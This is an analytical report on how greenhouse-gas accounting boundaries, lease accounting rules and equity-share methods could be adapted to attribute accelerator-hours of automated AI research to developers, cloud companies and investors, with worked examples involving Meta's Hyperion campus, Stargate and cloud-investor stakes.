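Frank Bold mainly objects that the Commission discarded EFRAG's rules, which were already more flexible than the original ones and matched the recommendations of GHG Protocol's working group. EFRAG advises the Commission on reporting standards. IBR-IRE, the Belgian institute of company auditors, also warns that the revision may make emissions boundaries less comparable. Companies must use the revised standards for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027 and may use them a year early, according to EFRAG's *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*.

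European law has thus moved toward letting companies choose their approach freely, while GHG Protocol is moving toward recommending one. The international rules won't automatically follow GHG Protocol either, because IFRS S2 refers specifically to the 2004 edition.

Letting developers choose between financial and operational control seems like a bad idea for compute. Suppose a developer's consolidated companies use 60 million accelerator-hours on automated research, including 20 million in a subsidiary where a partner has operational control. The developer also has operational control of a site outside its accounts, which uses 5 million. Its total is 60 million under financial control and 45 million under operational control (60 − 20 + 5). A developer that wanted to look less automated could cut its reported figure by a quarter by choosing operational control.

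### How well the accounts fit the purpose

The best argument for financial control is that an auditor has usually checked the boundary already. To approve consolidated accounts, the auditor has to look at shareholdings, voting rights and contracts that might give control to someone else. An auditor checking a compute report could start from the same list of subsidiaries instead of deciding from scratch who has the most power over each cluster.

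A developer would also find it fairly hard to manipulate the list of consolidated subsidiaries just to make its compute look smaller. If it removed a subsidiary from its accounts to hide 20 million accelerator-hours, it would lose the subsidiary's revenue and assets from them too, and investors would probably notice.

This argument is weaker for an entity that has lots of chips, large debts and no outside customers. A company may already want to keep such an entity out of its accounts, to make its debts look smaller. US standard setters introduced the variable interest entity test in 2003, after the energy company Enron had used unconsolidated entities to hide debt. The test makes it harder to keep these entities out of the accounts, but a company can still write a contract that gives somebody else the decisive powers. Outsiders may also be unable to check the list, because private companies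 in the United States generally don't have to publish their accounts.

GHG Protocol's minutes also list comparability as a reason for financial control. At the September 2025 meeting, one member wanted to make financial control the only permitted approach, to avoid the ambiguities of operational control. Another replied that the subgroup didn't have enough data to eliminate operational control, and that switching would be expensive for companies. A third pointed out that companies would have to pay to adapt anyway, because GHG Protocol was revising operational control too.

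However, the draft lets each company use its own accounting standard, so the accounts are less comparable than they look. The developer with 48 percent of the votes would count 30 million accelerator-hours under IFRS 10. Under US rules, a developer with the same stake would usually count none as direct compute, unless a contract gave it control or the part-owned company qualified as a variable interest entity. A compute rule could avoid this by specifying one accounting standard, but some developers would then need a second consolidation just for the compute report.

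The more serious problem is that accounting rules follow economic exposure, which is often a poor guide to who does the research. Suppose a developer hires an independent company to run 20 million accelerator-hours of experiments. The developer's staff choose the experiments and can stop them at any time, but the developer owns no shares and bears none of the company's losses. It wouldn't consolidate the company, so its direct compute would be zero under financial control, compared with 20 million accelerator-hours under the workload reading of operational control. Financial control can also overcount. A developer that owns 60 percent of a robotics company would count all of that company's automated research, even if the two research teams never spoke to each other.

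GHG Protocol recommends an additional figure to deal with a similar problem with emissions. Under the December draft, a company should separately report emissions under its operational control but not its financial control when financial control alone "fails to provide" a fair picture. By July 2026, the draft said a company should do this if doing so "enables" a fair representation. GHG Protocol's minutes for that month record that 22 of 41 members fully supported the new version, seven wanted minor edits, seven opposed it and five abstained. One member thought the earlier wording was more objective and easier to audit, which seems right, since almost any extra figure could help to give a fair picture.

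The same minutes record stronger support for another safeguard, with 31 of 38 members backing a recommendation that companies compare what is under their financial control with what is under their operational control. Companies would report the result when they explain why they didn't use the recommended approach. For a developer, this comparison would reveal the 20 million hours at the independent company.

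Both safeguards are only recommendations. A member of the boundaries subgroup warned in September 2025 that companies often choose the easiest route, and another added that they often treat "should" as if it meant "may". The additional figure would matter more for compute than it usually does for emissions, because a developer can direct research at a company in which it has no financial interest. A compute rule based on consolidated accounts should therefore require the additional figure.

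## Rented clusters: when cloud capacity counts as the developer's own

A developer that rents chips usually has no stake in the supplier, so consolidated accounts rarely settle who should report the compute. The rental contract might, because accountants treat some rentals as leases, and a lease can put chips on the developer's balance sheet even though another company owns them. The GHG Protocol has rules for leased assets, but they follow an older version of lease accounting, and members of its working group disagree about what should replace them.

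### Appendix F

Appendix F of the Corporate Standard contains the current rules, which depend on the type of lease. Both finance and operating leases let the lessee (the company that rents the asset) operate it. A finance lease also gives the lessee the risks and rewards of ownership, while an operating lease leaves them with the lessor (the company that rents it out). A lease that covers nearly all of a machine's working life is usually a finance lease, while one that covers a small part of it is an operating lease.

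A lessee with a finance lease counts the asset's emissions in scopes 1 and 2 under all three consolidation approaches, according to Deloitte's *7.3 Lessee Accounting for Emissions From Leased Assets*. With an operating lease, the lessee counts them in scopes 1 and 2 under operational control, but in scope 3 under financial control or equity share, because it doesn't own the asset for accounting purposes.

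The lessor does the reverse. It reports emissions from assets it rents out on a finance lease under scope 3. For assets on an operating lease, it reports emissions under scopes 1 and 2 if it uses the financial control or equity share approach, and under scope 3 if it uses the operational control approach.

Suppose a developer rents 16,000 chips for four years, and the chips are expected to last six. Under the old accounting rules, this would probably be an operating lease. The chips provide about 140 million accelerator-hours a year. The developer would count all of those hours as direct compute if it used the operational control approach, and none if it used financial control. If the developer and the cloud company use the same approach, exactly one of them counts each hour as direct, but if their approaches differ, both or neither could.

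The operational control result is only a presumption. Deloitte notes that a lessee with an operating lease can report the emissions in scope 3 if it shows that it lacks operational control and publishes its reasons. In Deloitte's view, control normally belongs to the party whose operating policies most affect "whether and, if so, when and in what quantity" the asset produces emissions. If the same test is applied to compute use instead of emissions, that party is normally the developer, so the test fits the workload reading of operational control better than the facility reading.

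### Why the table is out of date

Appendix F follows ASC 840, the old US lease standard, as Deloitte's *7.1 Overview* points out. ASC 840 kept operating leases off the lessee's balance sheet. ASC 842 has since replaced it in the United States, and companies that use international rules follow IFRS 16. Under both newer standards, a lessee records most leases as an asset (its right to use what it rents) and a debt (the rent it still owes).

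The developer with 16,000 chips would therefore have a four-year right to use them on its balance sheet. Appendix F would still treat their compute as someone else's under financial control, even though that approach is supposed to follow the accounts.

ASC 842 still distinguishes between finance and operating leases, but its criteria differ from those in Appendix F. IFRS 16 has dropped the distinction for lessees, though not for lessors, so a lessee using IFRS 16 has to classify its leases a second time just for its emissions report.

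### The lease test

The newer standards put more weight on who controls an asset's use. Under IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*, a contract is or contains a lease if the customer pays to control how an identified asset is used over some period. ASC 842 has a very similar definition. An accountant can apply it in four steps:

1. **Is there an identified asset?** The contract may name it, or the supplier may in effect pick it out by making it available. Part of an asset qualifies if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. A share of a fiber-optic cable's capacity doesn't qualify unless it is substantially all of the capacity.
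2. **Can the supplier swap it?** If the supplier has a substantive right to substitute another asset throughout the period, there is no lease. The right is substantive only if the supplier could make the swap in practice and would gain more from it than it would cost. Replacing an asset for repairs or an upgrade doesn't count.
3. **Does the customer get substantially all of the economic benefits from using it?** Exclusive use is the simplest way to meet this condition.
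4. **Does the customer direct its use?** The customer must be able to decide how and for what purpose the asset works during the period. If the contract or the design has already fixed those decisions, the customer can still qualify by operating the asset or by having designed it.

Two of the IFRS Foundation's worked examples involve servers. The first is a lease. A customer rents a particular server for three years and decides what to store on it and what to use it for, while the supplier repairs the server and replaces it only if it breaks. The second is a service, even though the servers are at the customer's premises. A telecommunications company installs them to provide a network service, and it alone decides how to configure them and when to replace them.

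#### A dedicated cluster

A three-year contract for sole use of a particular cluster of 20,000 chips would probably pass all four steps. The second is the most doubtful, because a large cloud company may have similar chips elsewhere. However, moving the developer would mean finding another 20,000 chips on a suitable network and transferring a great deal of data. Similarly, in the IFRS Foundation's aircraft example, the owner may substitute another aircraft at any time, but the contract is still a lease because refitting one to the customer's specifications would cost so much.

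It also doesn't matter that the cloud company's staff run the site. In another example, a customer has the right to all of a power plant's output and tells the supplier when to produce it and how much. The customer has a lease, even though the supplier operates and maintains the plant every day. The cloud company's acceptable-use policy wouldn't change the result either, just as restrictions on where the aircraft can fly don't change it.

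If the cloud company can rent the chips to other customers whenever the developer's jobs leave them free, the developer may not get substantially all of the benefits, which could change whether the capacity counts as its own. IFRS 16 sets no percentage for "substantially all", but accountants often take it to mean about 90 percent.

#### Reserved capacity in a shared region

Now the developer reserves 20,000 chips for three years in a region where the cloud company has 100,000 similar ones, and the cloud company chooses which chips to provide each day. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, describes a comparable rail transport contract in which the supplier has a large pool of similar cars and engines, chooses which to use for each delivery and can swap them at very little cost. The customer therefore has no lease. The developer wouldn't have a lease either, even though it would be paying for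 just as many chips and choosing every job they run.

Large training runs make this less clear, because the chips have to exchange data quickly and so usually need to be close together. A reservation for 20,000 networked chips might in practice mean using the same hall for three years. The cloud company would then have identified an asset by making it available, whatever the contract called it. If the developer can't readily tell whether the cloud company's right to swap the chips is substantive, IFRS 16 requires the developer to presume that it isn't.

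#### On-demand instances

An instance is a virtual machine that a customer rents by the hour or second. It often occupies only part of a server, and the provider can start the customer's next instance on different hardware, so the rental is almost always a service rather than a lease. A customer who did get a whole server for a weekend would have at most a short-term lease.

A contract is less like a lease when the provider does more of the work. The law firm A&O Shearman describes one kind of GPU rental in which the provider manages all the hardware and software. The customer mostly buys output, like the customer in the IFRS Foundation's example that orders a fixed quantity of shirts from a supplier with only one suitable factory. The factory is an identified asset, but the supplier decides how to run it, so there is no lease.

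#### One chip or the whole cluster

Accountants also have to decide whether to test each chip, each server or the whole cluster. They test an item separately if the customer can benefit from it on its own or with other available resources, and it isn't highly dependent on or interrelated with the other items. Grant Thornton's *Insights into IFRS 16* treats each battery in a fleet of electric buses as a separate item because each one powers a bus that can run independently. Chips that train one model together depend heavily on each other, so the cluster is probably the right unit. A server that processes users' queries by itself is more like a bus battery, and the supplier can swap it more easily.

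Lessees can keep leases of low-value items off their balance sheets, but a developer couldn't use this exemption by treating a cluster as thousands of small parts. The IFRS Foundation rejects similar treatment of modules that add storage to a server, because nobody would lease the modules without the server.

### Three options for replacing Appendix F

GHG Protocol asked a task force of six volunteers to propose a new approach. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #7* (2026), a set of slides from July, presents three options:

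- **Option A, balance sheet.** A company that has the leased asset on its balance sheet counts the emissions in scopes 1 and 2. A company that doesn't uses scope 3.
- **Option B, right of use.** The company with the right to use the asset counts the emissions in scopes 1 and 2, whether or not the lease is on its balance sheet. The other party uses scope 3.
- **Option C, depends on the consolidation approach.** Companies follow option A if they use financial control and option B if they use operational control.

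Each option has some outside support. Option B matches the revised European standards, under which the lessee reports the effects of using a leased asset as part of its own operations. Staff who work on the international disclosure standards recommended the balance sheet test for companies that use financial control, so their advice is closest to option C. GHG Protocol also considers option C the closest to Appendix F.

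The experts on organizational boundaries preferred option B, which got 47 percent of 19 responses after their June meeting. The full working group was more divided. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026) give the final result of the July poll and a ranking from the August meeting:

| Option | July vote | Ranked first in August | Ranked second | Ranked last |
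| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: balance sheet | 14 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| B: right of use | 11 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| C: depends on approach | 16 | 8 | 5 | 12 |

In July, 49 members responded and eight abstained. Option C came first with about a third of the responses, but in August it had the most last-place rankings. Options A and B each had 19 first- or second-place rankings and option C had 13, so option C seems to have strong supporters and many opponents. The August figures come from a smaller group at the meeting and don't include the survey that GHG Protocol planned to send afterward.

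According to the August minutes, the task force would bring a final proposal to the full group in the autumn. GHG Protocol had tentatively scheduled meetings for 15 September, 6 and 27 October, and 24 November. The Independent Standards Board and the 2027 public consultation could still change whatever the group agrees on.

#### The objections

The main complaint about option A concerns leases of 12 months or less, which a lessee can choose to keep off its balance sheet. The July slides give two examples of short leases that can produce significant emissions. A company might use a series of short vehicle leases exactly as it would a long-term fleet, or rent generators for a remote site with no grid connection.

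An earlier proposal, option A+, would have dealt with this by making lessees check whether their exempt leases belonged in scopes 1 and 2. GHG Protocol dropped it as too complicated, although the boundary experts had given it slightly more support than option C.

A member also warned in July that a company could reduce its reported scope 1 and 2 emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, without changing the emissions themselves. GHG Protocol acknowledged this as a disadvantage of options that rely heavily on the balance sheet.

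A different weakness of option B is that a lessor's emissions report would often not match its accounts, because lessors tend to keep the assets they rent out on their balance sheets but would report those assets' emissions in scope 3. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #14* (2026), a member replied that the report and accounts could still be compatible if the relevant scope 3 category showed those emissions clearly. Another member argued in August that GHG Protocol should treat option B's overlap with IFRS 16 as an advantage.

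The worry with option C is that companies could choose whichever approach made their emissions look better. One member leaned toward it anyway, partly because the people who prepare a company's emissions report may not have access to the details of its leases, which financial reporting staff usually manage.

#### The options applied to compute

The table shows which company would count the accelerator-hours as direct compute under options A and B.

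| Arrangement | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated cluster, four-year lease | Developer, and probably the cloud company too | Developer |
| Dedicated cluster, 12-month lease | Cloud company, if the developer uses the exemption | Developer |
| Reserved capacity in a shared region | Usually not a lease | Usually not a lease |
| On-demand instances | Not a lease | Not a lease |

Both companies appear in the first row because the same lease can put an asset on each of their balance sheets. The developer records its right to use the chips, and the cloud company continues to record the chips themselves if it classifies the lease as an operating lease.

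Short leases could be a bigger problem for compute than for most emissions. New chips come out so often that a developer may have good reason to avoid long leases, but it could also use short ones to shrink its reported total. A developer that owned 30,000 chips could sell them to a finance company and rent them back on successive 12-month leases. Under option A, about 263 million accelerator-hours a year would no longer count as its direct compute, even though its research hadn't changed. Accounting rules limit this practice, because a lessee has to include any extension it is reasonably certain to use, and a lease with an option to buy the asset can't be short-term. A developer might still avoid these limits by signing a new contract every year.

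Option B looks like the best of the three for compute, since it doesn't depend on the balance sheet and avoids option C's choice of approach. But it still misses reserved capacity. If two developers ran identical experiments on 20,000 chips for a year, one on a leased dedicated cluster and the other on reserved capacity, the first would have 175 million accelerator-hours of direct compute from its lease and the second would have none. The difference would depend on whether the cloud company could move the jobs to other chips, which has nothing to do with how much research AI systems are doing.

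The requirement for an identified asset makes sense on a balance sheet, because a company can't record an asset without knowing which one it is. It makes less sense for counting accelerator-hours, since an hour on one chip is as good as an hour on another of the same type. A compute rule could therefore drop the first two steps of the lease test and keep the fourth, which covers who directs the use. The result would be close to the workload reading of operational control.

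### What companies do now about cloud services and colocation

Companies generally treat cloud computing as a service when they report emissions. The cloud company counts emissions from the fuel and electricity its data centers use in its scopes 1 and 2, and the customer counts its share of those emissions in scope 3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each estimate that share for their customers by dividing data center emissions among them broadly according to use. A developer that copied this practice would report all of its cloud compute as indirect, including clusters that nobody else could use.

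Colocation is different because customers bring their own machines and rent space, power and cooling. The developer owns the chips and chooses the jobs, so the accelerator-hours count as direct compute under almost any test.

The emissions are harder to divide because a colocation customer, like the office tenant with central heating, depends on equipment that the landlord runs. According to Deloitte's guide, tenants that control their leased space also report the electricity they use there in scope 2, even if it is included in the rent. By analogy, a developer in a colocation site would report the electricity for its chips and its use of the site's cooling in scope 2. The site's operator would report any fuel it burned for cooling in scope 1.

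Practice in the property industry has been inconsistent. GRESB, an organization that assesses property companies for investors, used to classify emissions from landlord-controlled tenant spaces as scope 3 because they occurred in areas set aside for tenants. GRESB announced in *Realigning Scope classification for landlord-controlled tenant space emissions* (Landry) that it would change this from 2026 to match the operational control test. The old classification confused people and weakened owners' incentives. A rule that classified compute hours by the building where they ran would probably have similar problems.

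### What the contracts reveal

Announcements of AI rental contracts usually give the price and length, which aren't enough to apply the lease test. In November 2025, OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract that would give OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Seven years is too long for the short-lease exemption. If Amazon sets aside particular clusters for OpenAI and can't profitably move OpenAI to other clusters, OpenAI has a lease, and the hours are its direct compute under both options A and B. If Amazon can serve OpenAI from a shared pool, OpenAI is buying a service and neither option applies. With 200,000 chips, this would determine whether about 1.75 billion accelerator-hours a year count as OpenAI's direct compute.

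CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, disclosed contracts with OpenAI in 2025 worth up to about $22.4 billion. It calls the main contract a master services agreement, but the contract could still be a lease, because the test depends on the rights it grants rather than its title. To tell, readers would need to know whether OpenAI has sole use of particular machines, whether CoreWeave can move OpenAI's jobs to other machines, and who can use the chips when they are idle. A compute rule could require developers to disclose those three facts for every large rental, along with its start and end dates. These disclosures would reveal little about the research itself.

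Securities filings contain more about leases, but often the leases are for buildings. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, quotes a Meta filing about a data center campus in Louisiana that Meta is developing through a joint venture. The leases begin in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion, and cover the right to use "properties on the data center campus". If Meta fills the buildings with its own chips, the leases will matter for its electricity and cooling but hardly at all for its accelerator-hours.

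Lease totals for the big cloud companies have the same limitation. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in February that the five largest US cloud and data center companies had committed $662 billion to data center leases that hadn't yet begun. A company records a lease on its balance sheet only when the asset becomes available, so these commitments weren't yet on the balance sheets. Leaving them out is also right for compute, because nobody can run experiments in a data center that isn't available. The figure shows that a cloud company may be a tenant itself, so that one company owns the building, a second owns the chips and a third chooses the jobs.

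Sometimes the landlord doesn't even disclose the tenant's name. Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner that is moving into AI data centers, signed a 15-year lease in May worth at least $9.8 billion for a site in Texas. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), the company described the tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company". Outsiders can't tell from that description whether the tenant will use the site for its own research or rent it to someone else.

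The contracts are changing in different directions. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's Ratings, 2026) found that US data center leases, which used to last 10 to 15 years, are getting shorter to match the useful life of the computing equipment. *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes a move toward reserving GPU capacity and toward contracts for a set amount of computing performance. Both are less likely to pass the lease test than a contract for a particular cluster. If the shift to these arrangements continues, more rented compute will fall outside all three of GHG Protocol's options.

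The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Nvidia has announced a $500 billion arrangement under which technology companies can lease its chips instead of buying them, with money from investment firms such as Apollo and KKR. A developer that leased chips this way for several years and ran them itself would have direct compute under both option A and option B. Under option A, an investment firm that kept the chips on its own balance sheet might have to report the same hours, although it would have no part in the research.

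## Equity share: joint ventures and investors that supply compute

Some of the largest compute arrangements in AI involve ownership as well as rent. A developer may own part of the company that owns its data center, or a cloud company may own part of the developer it supplies. Equity share is the only one of the three consolidation approaches designed to divide an operation among all its owners. GHG Protocol plans to abolish it, and it also fits compute badly, though the arguments for it have some merit.

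### The percentage and what it measures

As a formula, the equity share rule is:

reported amount = economic interest × operation's total

Economic interest means a company's rights to the risks and rewards of an operation, and it normally equals the company's percentage of the shares. Climate Leaders' *Setting Organizational Boundaries*, guidance from a US Environmental Protection Agency program that closely followed the 2004 rules, states that when the two differ, economic substance overrides legal form, as it does under financial control. If two companies each own half of a venture's shares, but a contract gives one of them 70 percent of the profits and losses, that company reports 70 percent. The definition doesn't explain how to choose a percentage when one owner gets most of the profits and the other bears most of the losses.

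Small stakes are also a problem, because two descriptions of equity share treat them differently. Climate Leaders' table assigns zero to an investment that gives the owner neither financial control nor significant influence, even under equity share. But GHG Protocol slides from February 2025 say the approach covers all entities and operations "regardless of control or significant influence". Accountants usually look for significant influence at 20 to 50 percent ownership, so a company with a passive 14 percent stake might report 14 percent of an operation or none of it, depending on which description it followed.

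#### Joint financial control

Ownership percentages also matter under financial control when partners control a joint venture together, since each then counts only its share. Climate Leaders illustrates this with an invented chemicals group, Holland Industries. These are the percentages that Holland would count for four of its ventures:

| Venture | Holland's position | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control |
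| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahuna | One of three partners with joint financial control; Holland operates it | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| BGB | A subsidiary owns half, with joint financial control; the other partner operates it | 41.5 | 50 | 0 |
| QuickFix | Owns 43 percent, consolidates it and operates it | 43 | 100 | 100 |
| Nallo | Owns 56 percent but controls neither its finances nor its operations | 56 | 0 | 0 |

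Holland owns 83 percent of the subsidiary that holds a 50 percent stake in BGB, so Holland's equity share of BGB is 41.5 percent (0.83 × 50).

If each venture used 100 million accelerator-hours, Holland would report about 174 million under equity share, 183 million under financial control and 200 million under operational control. The totals are fairly close only because the differences for individual ventures happen to cancel out. For Nallo alone, Holland would report either 56 million or zero, depending on the method.

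The operational control approach can also mean that no partner reports a joint venture. Climate Leaders explains that if a jointly controlled operation sets its own operating policies, the partners count none of its emissions. A research laboratory with two corporate owners and an independent director could easily be in this position.

### The decision to drop it

Only 2 percent of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions in 2023 to CDP, which runs a global environmental disclosure system, used the equity share approach, according to GHG Protocol's December 2025 draft. In January 2025, GHG Protocol polled its subgroup on boundaries about the approach. Eight of 12 members wanted to eliminate it, three wanted to revise it and one wanted to keep it unchanged. In a follow-up survey, seven of 10 respondents favored elimination and none strongly opposed it.

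GHG Protocol expects the change to simplify boundary-setting and make companies' figures easier to compare. The change would also match the rules of the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, whose methods many banks and investors use. Under the draft, a company would still report all emissions from entities it financially controls, and it would report emissions from its other stakes in category 15 of scope 3, which covers investments.

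The draft would largely end the special treatment of joint financial control, since it lists joint ventures among the interests that belong in category 15 when a company lacks financial control. If two developers each own half of a venture that uses 100 million accelerator-hours, each reports 50 million hours of direct compute under the 2004 rule. Under the draft, if neither consolidates the venture, both report zero direct compute from it. The hours then count as direct compute only for the venture, so nobody would have to report them as direct compute if a disclosure law exempted the venture.

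#### What category 15 would contain

GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress update from March, would apply category 15 to every company with investments, whereas the current text is aimed mainly at financial institutions. GHG Protocol reports that 98 percent of the members who voted supported the change, partly because conglomerates and other non-financial companies can have large emissions in joint ventures and minority stakes.

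An investor would have to include its share of the other company's scope 3 emissions as well as scopes 1 and 2. For compute, it would similarly report a share of both direct and indirect compute. This would matter a lot for a developer that rents nearly all its compute, because its investors would otherwise report almost none of it.

The same draft changes how an investor calculates its share. The December text refers to the percentage of equity owned, but the March text puts both equity and debt in the denominator:

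investor's share = value of its equity stake ÷ (total equity + total debt)

Data centers often have a lot of debt, so the difference could be large. In a venture with $4 billion of equity and $16 billion of debt, an investor with 20 percent of the equity has a stake worth $800 million, or 4 percent of the combined $20 billion. If the venture used 100 million accelerator-hours, the investor would report 20 million under the December wording and 4 million under the March formula. Under the March formula, all the shareholders together would report 20 million, leaving the other 80 million to the lenders. That may be reasonable for emissions, since lenders help pay for the plant that produces them, but a pension fund that bought the venture's bonds has no useful information about anyone's AI research.

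Companies could also leave out up to 5 percent of their required scope 3 emissions, including those in category 15. With a similar allowance for compute, a large cloud company might be able to omit a small stake in a developer.

### The case for keeping it

The main argument for equity share in Climate Leaders' guidance is that a company should take responsibility for the emissions of activities it profits from. Equity share also gives investors the most complete picture of the company's risks, because it includes operations that the company doesn't control but may still have to pay for. But collecting data from a partner's operations can be expensive, and managers can only be held accountable for what they control.

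At the January 2025 meeting, a subgroup member said that scope 3 emissions get "more grace" than scopes 1 and 2. Another thought the choice of approach would matter less once GHG Protocol required scope 3 reporting, because the emissions would be reported somewhere. A third replied that the scope could still determine whether a company met its targets. They disagreed mainly about how closely people read scope 3, which at present does seem to get less scrutiny than scopes 1 and 2.

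Equity share has two further advantages for compute. A small change in a developer's stake causes only a small change in the hours it reports. Under financial control, a developer that cuts its stake in a laboratory from 51 to 49 percent might go from reporting all of the laboratory's hours to reporting none, while under equity share it would go from reporting 51 percent of them to 49 percent. Also, if every owner reports on the same basis, their shares add up to the laboratory's total.

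The argument from risk is weaker for compute. A company that owns 30 percent of a power plant may have to bear 30 percent of a carbon tax, but governments don't charge for accelerator-hours in the same way. The argument from profit is stronger because an investor in a successful developer will benefit from its automated research. But a regulator tracking that research probably cares more about who can direct it, stop it and use the results, and a 30 percent stake doesn't necessarily give an investor 30 percent of that control or access.

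### Ventures that own data centers

In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop Hyperion, its Louisiana campus (Meta, 2025). The funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). They are splitting about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions, and Meta manages the construction and the property.

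Meta has also signed operating leases for all the campus facilities, with an initial term of four years, according to Capacity, a trade publication on digital infrastructure. It will therefore have the use of the whole campus while owning 20 percent of it.

If Meta filled the campus with 500,000 chips and ran them all year, the chips would provide 4.38 billion accelerator-hours. If the whole campus were treated as one operation, equity share would assign 876 million of those hours to Meta and about 3.5 billion to the Blue Owl funds. Anyone comparing the two reports would conclude that an investment firm was doing four times as much computing as Meta, even though the firm might not be running any experiments.

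Equity share gives a better answer if the chips are treated as a separate operation from the campus. The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived infrastructure for power, cooling and connectivity. If Meta buys and owns the chips inside, it has a 100 percent economic interest in them, and its equity share of their hours is also 100 percent. But equity share only divides an operation among its owners, and it has no rule for deciding whether the operation is the campus or the chips. In this example, that decision changes Meta's figure by a factor of five.

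Even for the buildings, 20 percent is a poor description of Meta's economic interest. Converge Digest, a networking news site, lists options to extend the leases and a residual value guarantee that lasts 16 years. Such a guarantee obliges the tenant to cover some of the loss if it leaves and the property is worth less than an agreed amount. Meta could therefore bear more than 20 percent of the losses while receiving 20 percent of the gains. The initial contributions aren't a simple guide to its interest either. Fierce Network's *Investment firm to take 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion data center* reports that the Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, while Meta contributed land and unfinished construction and received about $3 billion back from the venture. Some of the funds' money is borrowed from the asset manager PIMCO and other bond investors, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland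 Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025).

The percentage would also stay the same if the tenant changed. Suppose Meta left after four years and another developer moved in with its own chips. If the campus is treated as the operation, Meta would still report 20 percent of the hours, even though a competitor was now using them for its own research.

The campus has since grown, and by July 2026 Meta's infrastructure budget for it had risen from $10 billion to $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). If Meta owned some of the new buildings outright, and the operation were again the campus rather than the chips, Meta would count the hours in those buildings at 100 percent and the hours in the venture's buildings at 20 percent. A training run that used both would be counted partly at each rate.

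#### Stargate

Stargate is harder to analyze because the name covers several companies and sites. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 and named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX as the initial equity funders. SoftBank would have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. These roles resemble financial and operational control, but the announcement gave no ownership percentages, and individual sites have had different owners.

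At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the data center developer Crusoe formed a venture with Blue Owl funds and another investor, Primary Digital Infrastructure, to own the buildings. Oracle rents them, fills them with chips and supplies the computing capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI wasn't among the venture's announced owners, so its equity share of the buildings would be zero, even if its researchers and agents chose every job. Under the plan for Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build the data center, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Here too, a stake in a company called Stargate wouldn't show how much of the site's compute OpenAI could use.

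For all of these ventures, it makes more sense to divide the hours by use than by ownership. Two companies can't use the same chip for different jobs at the same moment, so the capacity can be divided between them. The venture's records, or the tenants' own, should show how many hours each company used. Ownership could then appear in a separate column.

### Ventures that do research

Research results are different, because both partners can use all of them. Suppose two developers each own half of a laboratory whose agents spend 80 million accelerator-hours looking for better training methods. Equity share assigns 40 million to each developer. But if the laboratory finds a method that cuts training costs by a third, each developer can apply it in full to its next model, so 40 million understates the research that either can draw on.

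An owner's share may not match its access to the results either. A partner with 10 percent of the shares could have a license to everything the laboratory produces, while a financial investor with 60 percent might have no use for any of it.

The laboratory should probably report the 80 million hours as the reporting developer. Each partner could then list the laboratory by name, along with the laboratory's full 80 million hours and the partner's ownership percentage and rights to the results. Adding up the partners' lists would count the same hours twice, but a regulator could avoid that by using the laboratory's report for the total.

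If the law didn't apply to the laboratory, equity share would be a useful fallback. Each partner would report 40 million hours, so their reports would at least include all the hours between them. Otherwise, the hours could be missing from both partners' direct compute if the partners shared control equally and the laboratory's own managers set its policies.

### Investors that supply the developer

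Cloud companies have invested in the leading developers and partnered with them. The table lists the main links that the companies announced or court filings revealed in 2024 and 2025.

| Investor and developer | Stake or investment | Compute arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27 percent, in October 2025 | OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
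| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested by November 2024; a minority stake | A cluster of nearly 500,000 of Amazon's chips, with Anthropic due to use more than a million by the end of 2025 |
| Google and Anthropic | 14 percent, without votes or board seats, in court filings reported in March 2025 | Up to one million of Google's chips, announced in October 2025 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |

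OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold more shares since then, so these percentages will have changed. An equity share figure would therefore need a date, or a method for averaging the stake over the year. Otherwise an investor's reported compute could fall just because the developer had issued new shares.

An investor's stake in a developer has no fixed relationship to how much compute the investor supplies. Suppose a developer uses 1 billion accelerator-hours on automated research, including 600 million on the machines of an investor that owns 27 percent of the developer. If all these hours count as the developer's own, equity share attributes 270 million to the investor. If the developer moved all its work to a competing cloud company, the investor would still report 270 million. If the investor sold its shares but kept supplying the 600 million hours, it would report no hours on the basis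 of ownership.

Equity share attributes a company's compute to its owners, so it does not measure the compute that an investor supplies to a developer. Because the developer owns no shares in its investor, its equity share of the investor's data centers is zero, however many of their chips it uses.

The 270 million also depends on counting the hours from rented chips as the developer's. If the developer treats those chips as a service and owns chips that provide only 50 million hours, the investor's 27 percent comes to 13.5 million. The equity share rule doesn't cover which hours are the developer's, so another test has to establish that before the percentage is applied.

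The treatment of small stakes could also make the comparison between investors misleading. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI is above the level at which accountants usually presume significant influence, while Google's 14 percent stake in Anthropic came with no voting rights. Under Climate Leaders' version of equity share, Microsoft would probably count 27 percent of OpenAI's compute and Google would probably count none of Anthropic's, even though Google supplies Anthropic with a very large number of chips.

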